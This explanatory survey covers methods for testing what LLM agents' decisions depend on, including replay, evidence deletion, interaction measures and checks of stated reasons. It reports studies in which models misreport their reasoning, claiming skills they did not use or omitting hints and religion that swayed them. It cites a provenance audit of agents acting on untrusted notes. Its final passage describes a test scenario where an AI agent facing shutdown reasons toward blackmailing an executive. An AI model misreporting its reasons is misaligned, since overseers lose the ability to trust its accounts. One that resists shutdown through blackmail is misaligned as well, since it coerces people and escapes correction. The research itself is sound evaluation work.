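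Answering that narrower question requires reusing the original randomness, which is difficult with a language model. The software lays out the possible tokens along a line, each with a length equal to its probability, and a random number picks a point on the line. If an edit changes one token's probability, the tokens after it shift, and the same number may pick a different token. Mahale calculated how often two runs would still pick the same token if an edit moved 18% of the probability to other tokens. With the same random number, the runs matched in 41% of draws in one example with 32 tokens, and in as few as 0.4% with 100,000. The best possible method would make them match 82% of the time, but it needs the full set of probabilities from both runs, and Mahale has not tried it on a language model.

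### What a valid replay needs

To restart an agent from the middle of a run, the tester has to restore everything that can influence what happens next, including the agent's messages, the files and databases, and the internal state of the programs behind the tools.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp of Salesforce tested whether restoring a saved snapshot of an environment reproduces the live run. They used a fixed script instead of a language model so that variation in a model could not affect the result. Tool calls in their environment failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. They restored snapshots from 24 points and compared each continuation with the live run. The continuations diverged at 9 of the 24 points when the failure rate was 5%, and at 20 points when it was 20%.

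The snapshots had passed a check that they were identical, but they left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determines which calls fail. After restoration, the program was at a different position, so different calls failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored that position, none of the 24 continuations diverged at either failure rate.

Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another at all 24 points because they all started from the same wrong position. A tester who compared only the copies would have missed the error, so the comparison has to include the live run or a run rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps. The five copies also shared the same tool failures, so counting them as five independent runs would overstate the result's precision.

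This fault rules out measuring an effect with the original randomness, because the copies diverged from the live run about as often as runs with independent failures would. A tester can still measure an average effect with fresh randomness if every run gets its own failures and both arms have the same failure rate. The final grades never differed, because the script retried its failed calls, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would change a language model's behaviour.

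Tools can also make runs differ after an exact restoration. *ProbeID* (2026) reports that an agent's runs varied even when its model always chose the most likely token, because tool responses contained timestamps and failed calls led to different retries. Three repeats of the same 16 tasks produced 1,388, 1,372 and 1,343 tool calls that could be scored. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a steadier setup, in which at least half of the comparisons between repeats of unedited runs found the same sequence of steps.

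### Replaying the original action

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) include a control for these differences in every score. They give a model the full record of another agent's failed run and ask it to name one step and a better action for that step. They then restore the environment to the moment before the step, insert the new action, and let the original agent continue five times. The control is the same except that they insert the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates. Before either replay, the software repeats all the earlier actions and checks that every observation matches the log byte for byte.

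The control is necessary because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help. Canale and Soulis cite a dataset in which simply rerunning failed agents repaired 6.9% of the failures. For their own benchmark, they kept only failures that recovered in at most one of five unaided replays. Corrections from the highest-scoring model raised the success rate on these 62 failures by an average of 51.3 percentage points, but five continuations are too few to judge a single failure.

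The same control works for edits to evidence. In the insurance case, the tester restores the run to the moment before the agent receives the invoice, then gives one arm the original December invoice and the other the January version. If the agent approved the claim in the original run but approves it in only 70% of reruns with the December invoice, the tester should compare the January arm with 70%, not 100%. The tester also needs a placebo edit at the same step.

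### What to log

A tester can examine a past decision this way only if the logs contain enough of the original run. Mahale lists twelve requirements, and the table gives the ones that matter most for a test of evidence.

| What to log | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The order of the steps, and whose output each one used | The tester cannot tell which steps to keep fixed |
| The full input and output of every step | There is no original text to edit or put back |
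| What each tool read, and when | The replay may use a newer version of the database |
| Whether each tool can safely run again | The replay may pay a claim twice |
| The version of the model, its software and its hardware | An update may look like an effect of the edit |
| The source of the random numbers at each step | The tester can measure only average effects |

The log should record what the agent saw. In *Bridge Evidence*, the search software never showed the agent the same document twice, so its top ten results could include documents that the agent did not see at that step. Deleting one of those would not have changed what the agent saw, so it would not have been a valid test.

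When a tool pays money or sends messages, the replay should use a simulated version of it. Returning the logged response is enough if the agent makes the same request as before, but editing the evidence may lead it to make a different one. Mahale notes that recording the source of the random numbers takes no extra work if developers plan for it, but is impossible to add later. No company has yet tried to meet all the requirements on the list.

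In the European Union, people gained a right to an explanation of certain AI-assisted decisions before organisations had to keep the records that could support one. According to Mahale, Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It lets people affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit assessments, ask the organisation using the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties on technical documentation and automatic logging for these systems to 2 December 2027. From then, the Act requires organisations to keep logs for at least six months and the documentation for ten years. Mahale finds no minimum content for the logs of most high-risk systems and does not claim that Article 86 requires anyone to identify which step caused a decision. An organisation could therefore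 meet its duties to explain decisions and keep records, yet still lack the information to replay a run.

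## Evidence that overlaps or works only in combination

In the original insurance file, only the invoice gives the date of the damage. If a second document gives the same date, a tester can delete the date from the invoice and see no change in the agent's decision, even though the decision depends on that date. Tests that change one item at a time can also overstate the influence of evidence by counting the same effect twice.

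### Two claim files

In the first file, the policy expired on 31 December 2025, and both the garage invoice and an adjuster's note date the damage to 10 January 2026. Either date is enough to deny the claim. If the tester deletes one date, the agent still denies the claim because of the other. If the tester deletes both, the agent has no reason to deny the claim and asks when the damage happened. A tester who only deleted the dates one at a time would conclude that neither document mattered.

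In the second file, only the policy gives the expiry date and only the invoice gives the damage date. The agent needs both to work out that the damage happened after the policy expired, so deleting either date lowers the denial rate by 100 percentage points. The two effects add up to 200 points, although the rate can't fall by more than 100.

The two items are labeled A and B, and v( ) is the denial rate when the file contains only the items in brackets. The symbol ∅ means neither item. The table assumes an agent that always makes the same decision on the same file.

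| | First file: either is enough | Second file: both needed |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 0 | 0 |
| v(A) | 1 | 0 |
| v(B) | 1 | 0 |
| v(A, B) | 1 | 1 |
| Deletion effect of each item | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each item | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

The deletion effect of A is v(A, B) − v(B), the fall in the denial rate when A disappears from the complete file.

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the tester adds the items to an empty file one by one and records how much each raises the denial rate. An item's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. With two items, that is

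φ(A) = ½[v(A) − v(∅)] + ½[v(A, B) − v(B)]

In the first file this gives ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½, and in the second ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½. The values for A and B now add up to 1, the total change, so nothing counts twice. But both files give the same values. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the same numbers as the first file to prove that Shapley values cannot detect redundancy.

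Shapley values give documents less credit when they repeat the same information, and whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses them to value documents that contribute to a summary, and counts the reduced credit as an advantage. But if ten documents give the damage date, each gets a value of 1/10, and a tester who sees only that number may think the agent hardly uses the date.

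The *interaction* distinguishes the two files:

I(A, B) = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the first file and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the second. A negative interaction indicates that the items overlap, and a positive one indicates that they work together. In a file with more items, the Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over different selections of the other items. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the formula.

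Small interactions can mislead because a denial rate can't exceed 100%. Suppose the agent denies 10% of the time with neither item, 60% with either one alone and 95% with both (invented figures). The interaction is −0.15, which suggests overlap. But each item multiplies the odds of denial by about 13, whether or not the other is present, so the interaction is negative only because the rate has little room left to rise.

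### Copies of a fact in real documents

Overlap like that in the first file is common in long documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions from a benchmark that lists where each answer appears in a long PDF. In their main sample, 19.5% of questions depended on a fact that also appeared elsewhere in the document. A human review suggested that the true share was closer to a third, because the first search had missed some copies. Copies were most common in financial reports, where they existed for 14 of 26 questions (54%), compared with 4% of questions about tutorial slides.

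Yuan and colleagues then covered facts with grey boxes, or replaced them with a placeholder when the model read only text. When they covered only the listed place, 76% to 94% of previously correct answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they covered every known copy, 20% to 53% did. For 41% to 56% of the answers, covering the listed place left the answer correct but covering every known copy made it wrong. Covering random lines of the same total area changed far fewer answers.

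These rates come from only 25 to 32 questions per model. Every input contained a copy by design, so the rates measure how often a single deletion misleads when there is a copy, not how often it misleads in general.

Yuan and colleagues distinguish three questions a tester may have: whether the answer needs a particular passage, whether it depends on the fact in that passage, and which passage the model took the fact from. Deleting one passage answers the first question and deleting every copy of the fact answers the second, but neither test shows which passage the model used. In the first insurance file, deleting both dates shows that the denial depends on the damage date, but not that the agent took the date from the invoice.

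Searching for matching text to delete every copy of a fact can also turn up unrelated passages, because a figure such as "41%" can recur with a different meaning. In the study, covering every block that contained the key text removed the fact effectively, but it also changed whether the model was right on 9.5% of control questions, whose fact had no known copy. A second method used a model to check whether each candidate stated the same fact. This reduced the share of affected control questions to 3.3% and closed 78% of the gap between covering one place and covering all the known copies. It still missed many copies across the full documents, so a tester should also look for them by hand.

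### Testing an item against a changed background

Under the usual legal test, something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened "but for" it. Neither document in the first file passes this test, because the agent would still have denied the claim if only that document had been removed. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles such cases by letting the tester change other evidence first. To test the invoice, the tester removes the date from the adjuster's note and checks whether the denial now depends on the invoice. It does, so the invoice is a cause of the denial, and by the same reasoning so is the note. A further condition is meant to exclude items that matter only because the other evidence was changed.

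Halpern (2015) withdrew this permission in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Under the modified definition, the tester may hold other facts as they actually were but may not change them. The two dates together are then the cause of the denial, and each is only part of a cause. In the second file, each date passes the but-for test, so each is a cause under every version of the definition. Halpern considers it an advantage that the modified version distinguishes the two situations, though he concedes that some people will prefer to call each overlapping item a cause.

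He made the change because, under the older versions, some things count as causes even though they seem to have had no effect. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote into a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. If the coffee had contained poison, survival would have depended on the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause under the older versions. Under the modified version, it is only part of a cause, together with the absence of poison.

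Even this seems to give the antidote too much credit. But the drinker survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, just as the agent denies the claim if the invoice or the note gives the January date, so a definition that uses only the equations has to treat the two cases alike. Halpern had already argued in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that causal judgements also depend on what normally happens.

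The modified version also has critics. Suppose the adjuster copied the date in the note from the invoice. Changing the invoice before the adjuster read it would have changed both documents, so under the modified version the invoice is a cause. Changing only the note would have made no difference, so the note is not even part of a cause, although the agent read the same date in both. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) discusses a similar case and treats it as ordinary overdetermination, in which both items are causes.

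The order in which the agent reads the documents can also matter. If the agent reads the note, decides to deny and never opens the invoice, the note seems to be the real cause. It is also the cause under the modified definition if the analysis includes which documents the agent opened. When the tester deletes the date from the note and keeps the invoice unopened, as it actually was, the denial disappears. For an agent that uses tools, the log of tool calls shows which documents it opened.

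Halpern admits he knows of no convincing way to prove that one definition is right. A tester can avoid the dispute by reporting that neither deletion alone changed the decision, but deleting both did.

### The case against changing one thing at a time

Mathematical modellers have a similar problem because they often test a model by varying one input while keeping the others at their standard values. Saltelli and Annoni use geometry to criticise this practice in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*.

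With two inputs, all possible combinations form a square, with the standard values at its centre. Changing one input at a time tests only points on a cross through the centre. The cross fits inside the largest circle that the square can hold, which covers 79% of its area. With three inputs, the largest sphere fills 52% of the cube. With ten, the corresponding share is

π⁵ / (2¹⁰ × 5!) ≈ 0.0025

which leaves 99.75% of the combinations outside. Saltelli compares this to "total blindness" about how the model behaves when all its inputs can vary.

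The same problem arises with evidence that is either present or absent. Ten items can form 1,024 different files, and the complete file plus ten single deletions covers 11 of them. The untested files don't necessarily matter. Many of the combinations would never occur in an insurer's work, and if each item had the same effect whatever else the file contained, the 11 results would be enough to predict all the others. But a tester can't determine from single deletions whether the effects are independent.

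### An audit of trusted and untrusted evidence

In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act on evidence that has no authority over the decision. For example, an agent has to email a contract to Alice. A trusted directory gives her address, but the prompt also contains an old address from memory and an untrusted note that names other recipients. The agent may choose the correct address when the directory result is present but use the old one when that result is missing.

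The audit uses 450 tasks, 250 of them new and 200 adapted from two existing benchmarks. Each task contains eight removable pieces of evidence, and the agent chooses its next tool call. The audit checks the tool and two of its arguments separately, because an old email address is evidence for the wrong recipient but not against sending an email.

In the main test, Liao and colleagues added a statement to the prompt and changed only its source label, from trusted and current to untrusted and external. Across five models, the new label changed the agent's choice in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the correct action and in 1.7% when the statement supported it. The gap ranged from 0.2 to 8.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

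Most of the changes in the competing cases were improvements. Relabelling the statement as untrusted corrected 4.0% of the choices and made 1.2% wrong. The models still didn't disregard untrusted statements, since their error rate was 6.7% with no added statement, 9.5% with an untrusted competing statement and 12.2% with a trusted one. The 12.2% may overstate the errors, because an agent that follows a trusted statement against other trusted evidence isn't clearly wrong.

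These figures come from prompts that stated which sources had authority. With that statement, the error rate with an untrusted competitor fell from 14.9% to 9.5%. Most of the improvement came from one Mistral model, whose rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite showed no clear improvement.

In a second test, Liao and colleagues checked whether valid evidence had hidden the influence of unauthorised competing evidence. They compared three prompts: the complete prompt, one that lacked a piece of valid evidence, and one that lacked both that piece and all the unauthorised competing evidence. In 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons across four models, the agent was right with the complete prompt, wrong without the valid evidence, and right again when the competing evidence was also removed.

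In one such case, a customer had authorised two bags, but an old preference listed four. Qwen3-4B answered two with the complete prompt, four when only the authorisation was removed, and two when both were removed. Deleting only the old preference would probably have changed nothing, because the model already gave the right answer with the complete prompt.

The 2.4% rate counts changes in only one direction. With the authority policy in the prompt, Qwen3-4B's error rate rose from 26.5% to 27.7% when the competing evidence was removed, so the removal must have introduced more errors than it corrected. When a prompt lacks a fact that the agent needs, many of the answers may be guesses. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that these shortened prompts may not determine the right action, and that the pattern doesn't identify which competing item caused an error.

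They also scored all 256 combinations of the eight items for every choice, for a total of 345,600 scores per model. Each score uses the model's token probabilities to measure how strongly it favours the correct answer. They used these scores to calculate interactions among groups of up to three items.

Unauthorised competing evidence took part in slightly more of the interaction than it would have with random labels. The excess averaged 2.7 percentage points over incomplete prompts, but it vanished near the complete prompt and reversed in a comparison with other items that proposed a rival answer. The interactions may therefore reflect competition between answers and have little to do with authority. A simpler measure, the size of the change in score, was also better at predicting which actions would change.

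The audit has other limits. Liao and colleagues deliberately mixed good and bad evidence, so their percentages do not estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary use. The source was only a label in the prompt, and an agent may respond differently when information actually arrives through another tool. Independent annotators agreed with 78.9% of the original evidence labels. The scores require token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. The tasks cover a single next action, not a long run.

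### Varying many things at once

A *factorial* experiment varies several items together and includes every combination. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) does this with freelancer profiles and project descriptions to estimate the effect of each attribute and the interactions between attributes. When there are too many combinations to test, a tester can use a random sample of them.

When each item is present in a random half of the runs, every run provides information about every item. Suppose a tester has 800 runs to study eight items, and decision rates are near 50%. This design estimates each item's effect with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the tester instead divides the runs equally among the complete file and eight single deletions, the standard error is about 7.5 points. Single deletions would need about 3,600 runs to match the random design.

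A single deletion, however, measures an item's effect in the actual file, while a factorial experiment averages that effect over many versions of the file. In the first claim file, the invoice has no effect when the adjuster's note is present and the full effect when it is absent, for an average of ½. The average is also ½ in the second file, so a factorial experiment can distinguish the two files only if the analysis includes the interaction. In the 800-run example, the interaction has a standard error of about 7 points, twice that of a single item's average effect, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many runs.

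Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, used random combinations to study shopping agents. Their agents chose one of eight products on a simulated shopping page. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 pages with random product positions and promotional tags, and with random changes to prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They then estimated how much each attribute added to a product's score U. The probability that the agent chooses product j is

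P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈)]

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" tag adds 1.06 to U, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by exp(1.06), or about 2.9. The table gives the estimated effect of three changes on a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
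| Add "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Raise rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row also made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. Telling the agents to ignore position did not remove the effect of position. These estimates apply to models from 2025, and one update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row to the top.

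The formula has no interaction terms, so it assumes that an extra 0.1 in the rating adds the same amount to U whatever else is on the page. Another experiment by Allouah and colleagues suggests that this is wrong. They made all eight products identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. The formula predicts that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose that product less than 20% of the time, but the model chose it in about 71% of trials. A small difference in rating probably affects the choice more when nothing else distinguishes the products. Because the attributes varied at random in the data used to fit the formula, those data could also be used to estimate some of the missing interactions.

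The test with identical products also has a right answer, so a failure is easy to interpret. The larger experiment can show which attributes influence an agent's choices, but not which product it should have bought.

Random combinations are harder to use with a claim file than with a shopping page. On a shopping page, any price can appear next to any rating, but in a claim file, random dates on an invoice, a photo report and an adjuster's note would often contradict one another. A tester can delete items at random instead, though some of the resulting files would be too incomplete to support a sensible decision.

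### When pairs of edits are enough

Deleting items in pairs is a compromise between deleting them one at a time and testing every possible combination. The table compares the designs for a file with eight items.

| Design | Versions of the file | What the tester can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Single deletions | 9 | Whether the decision needs each item when all the others are present |
| Single and paired deletions | 37 | Also whether two items overlap or work together |
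| Every combination | 256 | Interactions among any number of items |

With 20 items, the first design needs 21 versions, the second 211 and the third more than a million. Each version also needs enough runs to distinguish an effect from ordinary variation.

To interpret a pair of items, the tester compares the effect of deleting both with the sum of the effects of deleting each alone. In the first claim file, the single effects add up to 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the documents overlap. In the second, the single effects add up to 2 and the joint effect is 1, so the agent needs both dates.

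Deleting items in pairs is enough when no interaction involves more than two items. It fails if three documents give the damage date, because deleting any two leaves the third. The tester should therefore search the file for copies first and treat all copies of one fact as a single item. The tester can also delete all the items under study at once. If that changes the decision although no single or paired deletion did, at least three items overlap.

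Testing items in pairs can also help to decide which ones to test more fully. Liao and colleagues added unrelated material to some of their tasks to bring each to 16 items, then used a preliminary test to choose eight for closer study. Testing items singly took 101 prompts and kept 78.6% of the unauthorised competing items. Adding pairs took 193 prompts and kept 87.8%, while testing every group of up to three items would have taken 697. The added material was clearly marked as unrelated, so the choice would probably be harder in a real file.

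## Comparing measured effects with the agent's stated reasons

Once a tester knows whether an edit changes the agent's decision, they can use the result to check the agent's *stated reasons* for that decision. These reasons may appear in the reasoning text the agent writes before deciding, in the letter to the customer, or in the agent's answer to a later question.

### Four combinations

In the insurance test, the damage date either changes the decision or doesn't, and the agent either cites the date or doesn't.

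| | Agent cites the damage date | Agent does not cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Date changes the decision | It denies the January claim and says the damage came after the policy expired | It denies the January claim and says the photographs are unclear |
| Date does not change the decision | It approves both claims and says it checked the date against the policy | It approves both claims and mentions only the photographs |

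If an agent denies a claim because of the date but cites the photographs, it will send a reviewer to the wrong document. An agent that approves both claims and says it checked the date gives the insurer false confidence in its approvals. If it mentions only the photographs, it may be describing its behavior accurately, but it still gets the January claim wrong.

Even an agent that responds to the date and says the policy had expired might have balked at any date in 2026.

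The tester needs repeated runs to place a case in this table and should record the agent's stated reasons in both arms.

### Asking after the decision

An agent told in advance to list the evidence it used may read more carefully or choose a decision that is easier to defend. The test would then measure how the agent behaves when it expects to explain itself. To avoid this, Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, record the answer first, then ask about it in a separate message and forbid the model to revise the answer.

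A model asked afterwards what its answer depended on has to infer this, because it has the transcript but not the run without the evidence. The wording of the question can also prompt a claim about what the model used. For example, Hu and colleagues list the available items by name and ask the model to sort them into used and unused.

To check whether the order mattered, they asked for the answer and the explanation together. The models still claimed use in 98% to 100% of cases, so the high rate in their study does not come from asking for the explanation second. This control doesn't show whether a differently worded question would have produced fewer claims.

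### An audit of claimed skill use

Hu and colleagues studied *skills*, written procedures that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. Their method, BACKTRACE, compares a model's answers with and without a skill, then checks the result against the model's own report of what it used.

The experiment used 300 logic problems and 283 competition mathematics problems. In each logic problem, the model has to apply a chain of rules to decide whether a statement about invented categories is true or false. It is designed so that applying one of the rules backwards leads to the wrong answer. Twelve models did the logic problems and six of them also did the mathematics.

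Each problem came in seven conditions: no skill, the correct procedure, a paraphrase of that procedure, a misleading version of it that allowed the model to apply rules backwards, the correct procedure under another skill's name, a different procedure under the correct name, and a complete procedure for an unrelated kind of task.

The table gives the logic results for the correct and irrelevant procedures. "Changed" is the share of answers that differed from the answer the model gave without a skill, and "claimed" is the share of cases where the model said it had used the skill.

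| Model | Correct: changed | Correct: claimed | Irrelevant: changed | Irrelevant: claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 100% | 44% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29% | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 21% | 100% | 25% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 38% | 98% | 38% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 33% | 99% | 35% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 20% | 100% | 17% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 38% | 99% | 37% | 96% |
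| GPT-4.1-mini | 9% | 100% | 11% | 9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 19% | 97% | 19% | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1% | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 56% | 100% | 10% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

When agents claimed to have used the correct procedure, 44% to 99% of their answers were the same as without it. Hu and colleagues call this *performative use*. In the opposite error, *silent uptake*, the answer changes but the agent doesn't claim to have used the procedure. Silent uptake made up at most 11% of the changed answers when the procedure was correct, but anywhere from none to all of them when it was irrelevant.

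The irrelevant procedure serves as a placebo edit. It changed answers about as often as the correct procedure did, or more often, in ten of the twelve models on logic and all six on mathematics. Much of the measured "use" may therefore be a reaction to extra text in the prompt. Several models also scored close to 50% on the true-or-false problems without a skill, so a small disturbance could change their answers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also ran each condition only once, so they could not measure how much the answers vary between identical runs.

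Qwen2.5 14B never reported using the irrelevant procedure, although 31% of its answers changed when the procedure was added. The study's definition counts all of those changes as silent uptake. But the model's reports may have been accurate, because the added text could have affected an answer without the model following the procedure.

The direction of the changes is better evidence than their number that a skill's content mattered. For Qwen2.5 14B, the correct procedure and an irrelevant one each changed about 30% of answers, but the correct one raised accuracy by 17 percentage points and the irrelevant one by 1. For GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, the correct procedure raised accuracy by 49 and 52 points, and by 43 and 50 points when it was given another skill's name. A different procedure under the correct name changed accuracy by +7 and −1 points, yet the two models claimed to have used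 that procedure in 85% and 100% of cases.

Reading the reasoning text did not reveal which answers depended on the skill. A judge model that saw the skill and the reasoning flagged 76% of runs. The answer had changed in 31% of the flagged runs, compared with 34% of all runs.

### What it means to use a procedure

Hu and colleagues also gave the models 200 easier logic problems without traps. Eight of the twelve models solved every problem with and without the correct procedure, and always said they had used it. The researchers count all of these claims as performative.

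That is too harsh if the models followed the procedure and reached an answer they would have reached anyway. A claims handler who follows a checklist has used it, even if an experienced handler would have made the same decision without one. Hu and colleagues concede that a model may have used a skill even when its answer doesn't change, because the skill may still have affected the model's computation, or the model may have learned an equivalent procedure in training. In tests that change evidence, the answer may stay the same because another document in the file supplies the same fact.

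The audit prompts a model to list the skills it used, but scores the list by whether the model's answer to the task would have been different without them. A model could therefore fail by truthfully listing a skill that it used but that didn't change its answer. To test whether an agent can identify what its decision depends on, the tester should ask it whether the decision would have been the same without the item.

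The results for teams of agents have a similar problem. When no agent had a skill, the teams still named a skill or a source in 59% to 100% of logic runs. But the form asked them to name the skills they had used, and the study counts any name as an error. In one published example, a team with a skill gave "logical reasoning" and "derivation", which describe what it did rather than invented documents.

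### Hints and suggestions

Earlier experiments tested a model's stated reasons by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. The hint can shift the model's answers even when its reasoning never mentions the hint. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Anthropic researchers (2025) as showing that a model's reasoning can omit information that influenced its answer.

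These experiments focus on omissions, so a model that cited every hint would appear honest. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) also count the opposite error, crediting a suggestion that made no difference. They asked eleven recent models factual questions with a user's suggested answer. The models had to end with a line naming the information their answer depended on, or "none".

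Zhou and colleagues then asked each question four times without the suggestion. They called the suggestion influential if the model had given the suggested answer with it but gave that answer at most once without it. They called it non-influential if the model gave the suggested answer at least three times without the suggestion, or had not given that answer with it. They left out cases where the model gave the suggested answer exactly twice without the suggestion.

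Nine of the eleven models credited only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of them, but also 65% of the non-influential ones. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the non-influential ones. Each model's score is the average of the share of influential suggestions it credits and the share of non-influential ones it leaves out. GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the eleven, 0.66, and GPT-5 mini scored 0.53. A model that credited suggestions at random would score 0.50.

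Four repeats are few, so some of the labels will be wrong. Suppose a suggestion has no effect and the model gives the suggested answer 30% of the time anyway. When the model happens to give it in the first run, the probability of at most one match in the four repeats is

0.7⁴ + 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.65

Under the rule, the suggestion would therefore count as influential about two times in three, and a model that correctly wrote "none" would be marked wrong in those cases. Such errors matter less for questions that a model answers consistently.

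Zhou and colleagues also trained smaller models to write a more accurate final line. They kept each model's reasoning and answer, and replaced only the last line with what the repeats had shown. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the final line's score from 0.49 to 0.86. Training the same model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning succeeded in the reasoning, which scored 0.74, but left the final line at 0.50. An insurer that reads only the letter to the customer could therefore miss an admission in the agent's notes.

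The improvement is less impressive compared with a rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it. That rule scores 0.76 to 0.89, although it gives users no information they can't already see. When the answer agrees with the suggestion, it is harder to tell whether the answer would have been the same anyway, and the trained models could do this to some extent. Training on user suggestions alone made the models worse at crediting other kinds of information, such as retrieved passages.

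### Searching for influences nobody planted

A hint test covers only the influence that the tester thought to add. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for other influences on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model read 30 sample files and proposed features that might affect the decision. Other models then wrote two versions of each file, one with the feature and one without, and checked whether the tested model's reasoning cited the feature as a reason for its decision.

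The method reports a feature if it shifts decisions significantly and the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped. Merely repeating the feature doesn't count as citing it, but calling it "not a factor" does. In the hiring test, the method found that QwQ-32B favored candidates with better Spanish by 4 percentage points. The other six models cited Spanish too often for the method to report it.

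In one loan test, a single sentence gave the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version but as outweighed by the applicant's other strengths in the other.

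The 12.4% figure may understate how often the model cited religion when it affected the output, because some flips would have happened without the edit. If the published p-value comes from the usual form of McNemar's test, there were about 350 flips, roughly 220 in favour of the minority-religion version and 130 against. Flips that would have happened anyway should balance out, so the edit caused at least about 90, the difference between the two groups. The model cited religion in about 43 pairs. Even if all of these were among the 90, it didn't mention religion in more than half of them.

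Macar and colleagues examined how an influence can change an answer without appearing in the reasoning. They gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint suggesting a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, together with the first part of that reasoning, and let the model continue it 100 times.

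The more of the reasoning Macar and colleagues copied over, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual rather than caused by a single sentence. They conclude that the hint nudges many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with the hint.

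Part of the gradual rise would probably appear without a hint, because reasoning that ends in answer B makes B more likely as more of it is copied. Comparing this rise with the one produced by unhinted reasoning that reached the same wrong answer would show how much the hint adds. The experiment still shows that reasoning can influence an answer while leaving out something that influenced the reasoning. In the insurance case, a January date might make the agent examine the photographs more critically, and its complaint about them could then help cause the denial.

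### When a reversed step changes nothing

Testers can also edit the reasoning itself. *Project Ariadne* does this by reversing the first step. If the final answer stays the same, the paper calls the original reasoning "theater", meaning the reasoning did not produce the answer.

The answer stayed the same in 96% of cases for science questions, 92% for general knowledge and 20% for mathematics. In one case, the edit made the agent start from the premise that humans are not causing global warming, but its final answer was almost identical to the original.

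However, the paper also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. An agent that does this has read the reversed step and reasoned about it. Suppose a tester inserts "the damage occurred in January" into the insurance agent's notes. The agent rereads the invoice, finds the December date and approves the claim as before. An agent that ignores its notes would give the same answer, but only the agent that ignores its notes fits the description "theater".

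The tester can distinguish the two by checking the later steps for a correction, or by changing the invoice as well so that the agent has no December date to return to. The second test doesn't work for questions about well-known facts, because the agent can correct the error from what it learned in training. Mathematics may have given such a different result because the agent is less likely to remember the answer to a particular calculation.

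The paper's numbers are also unclear. It describes a set of 500 questions but bases its overall rate of 76.7% on 30 audited traces. The rates for the three subjects can't all come from 30 traces, because rates that round to 96%, 92% and 20% require at least 23, 12 and 5 traces respectively, or 40 in total. The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the rates may not apply to newer models trained to reason at length before answering.

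### Foreign text and the model's own text

An inserted sentence may also have little effect because it doesn't fit what the model was writing. Macar and colleagues tested this with a scenario in which an AI agent reads company emails, learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and finds evidence of his affair. They took reasoning that led to blackmail and inserted a sentence that might discourage the blackmail, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical concern.

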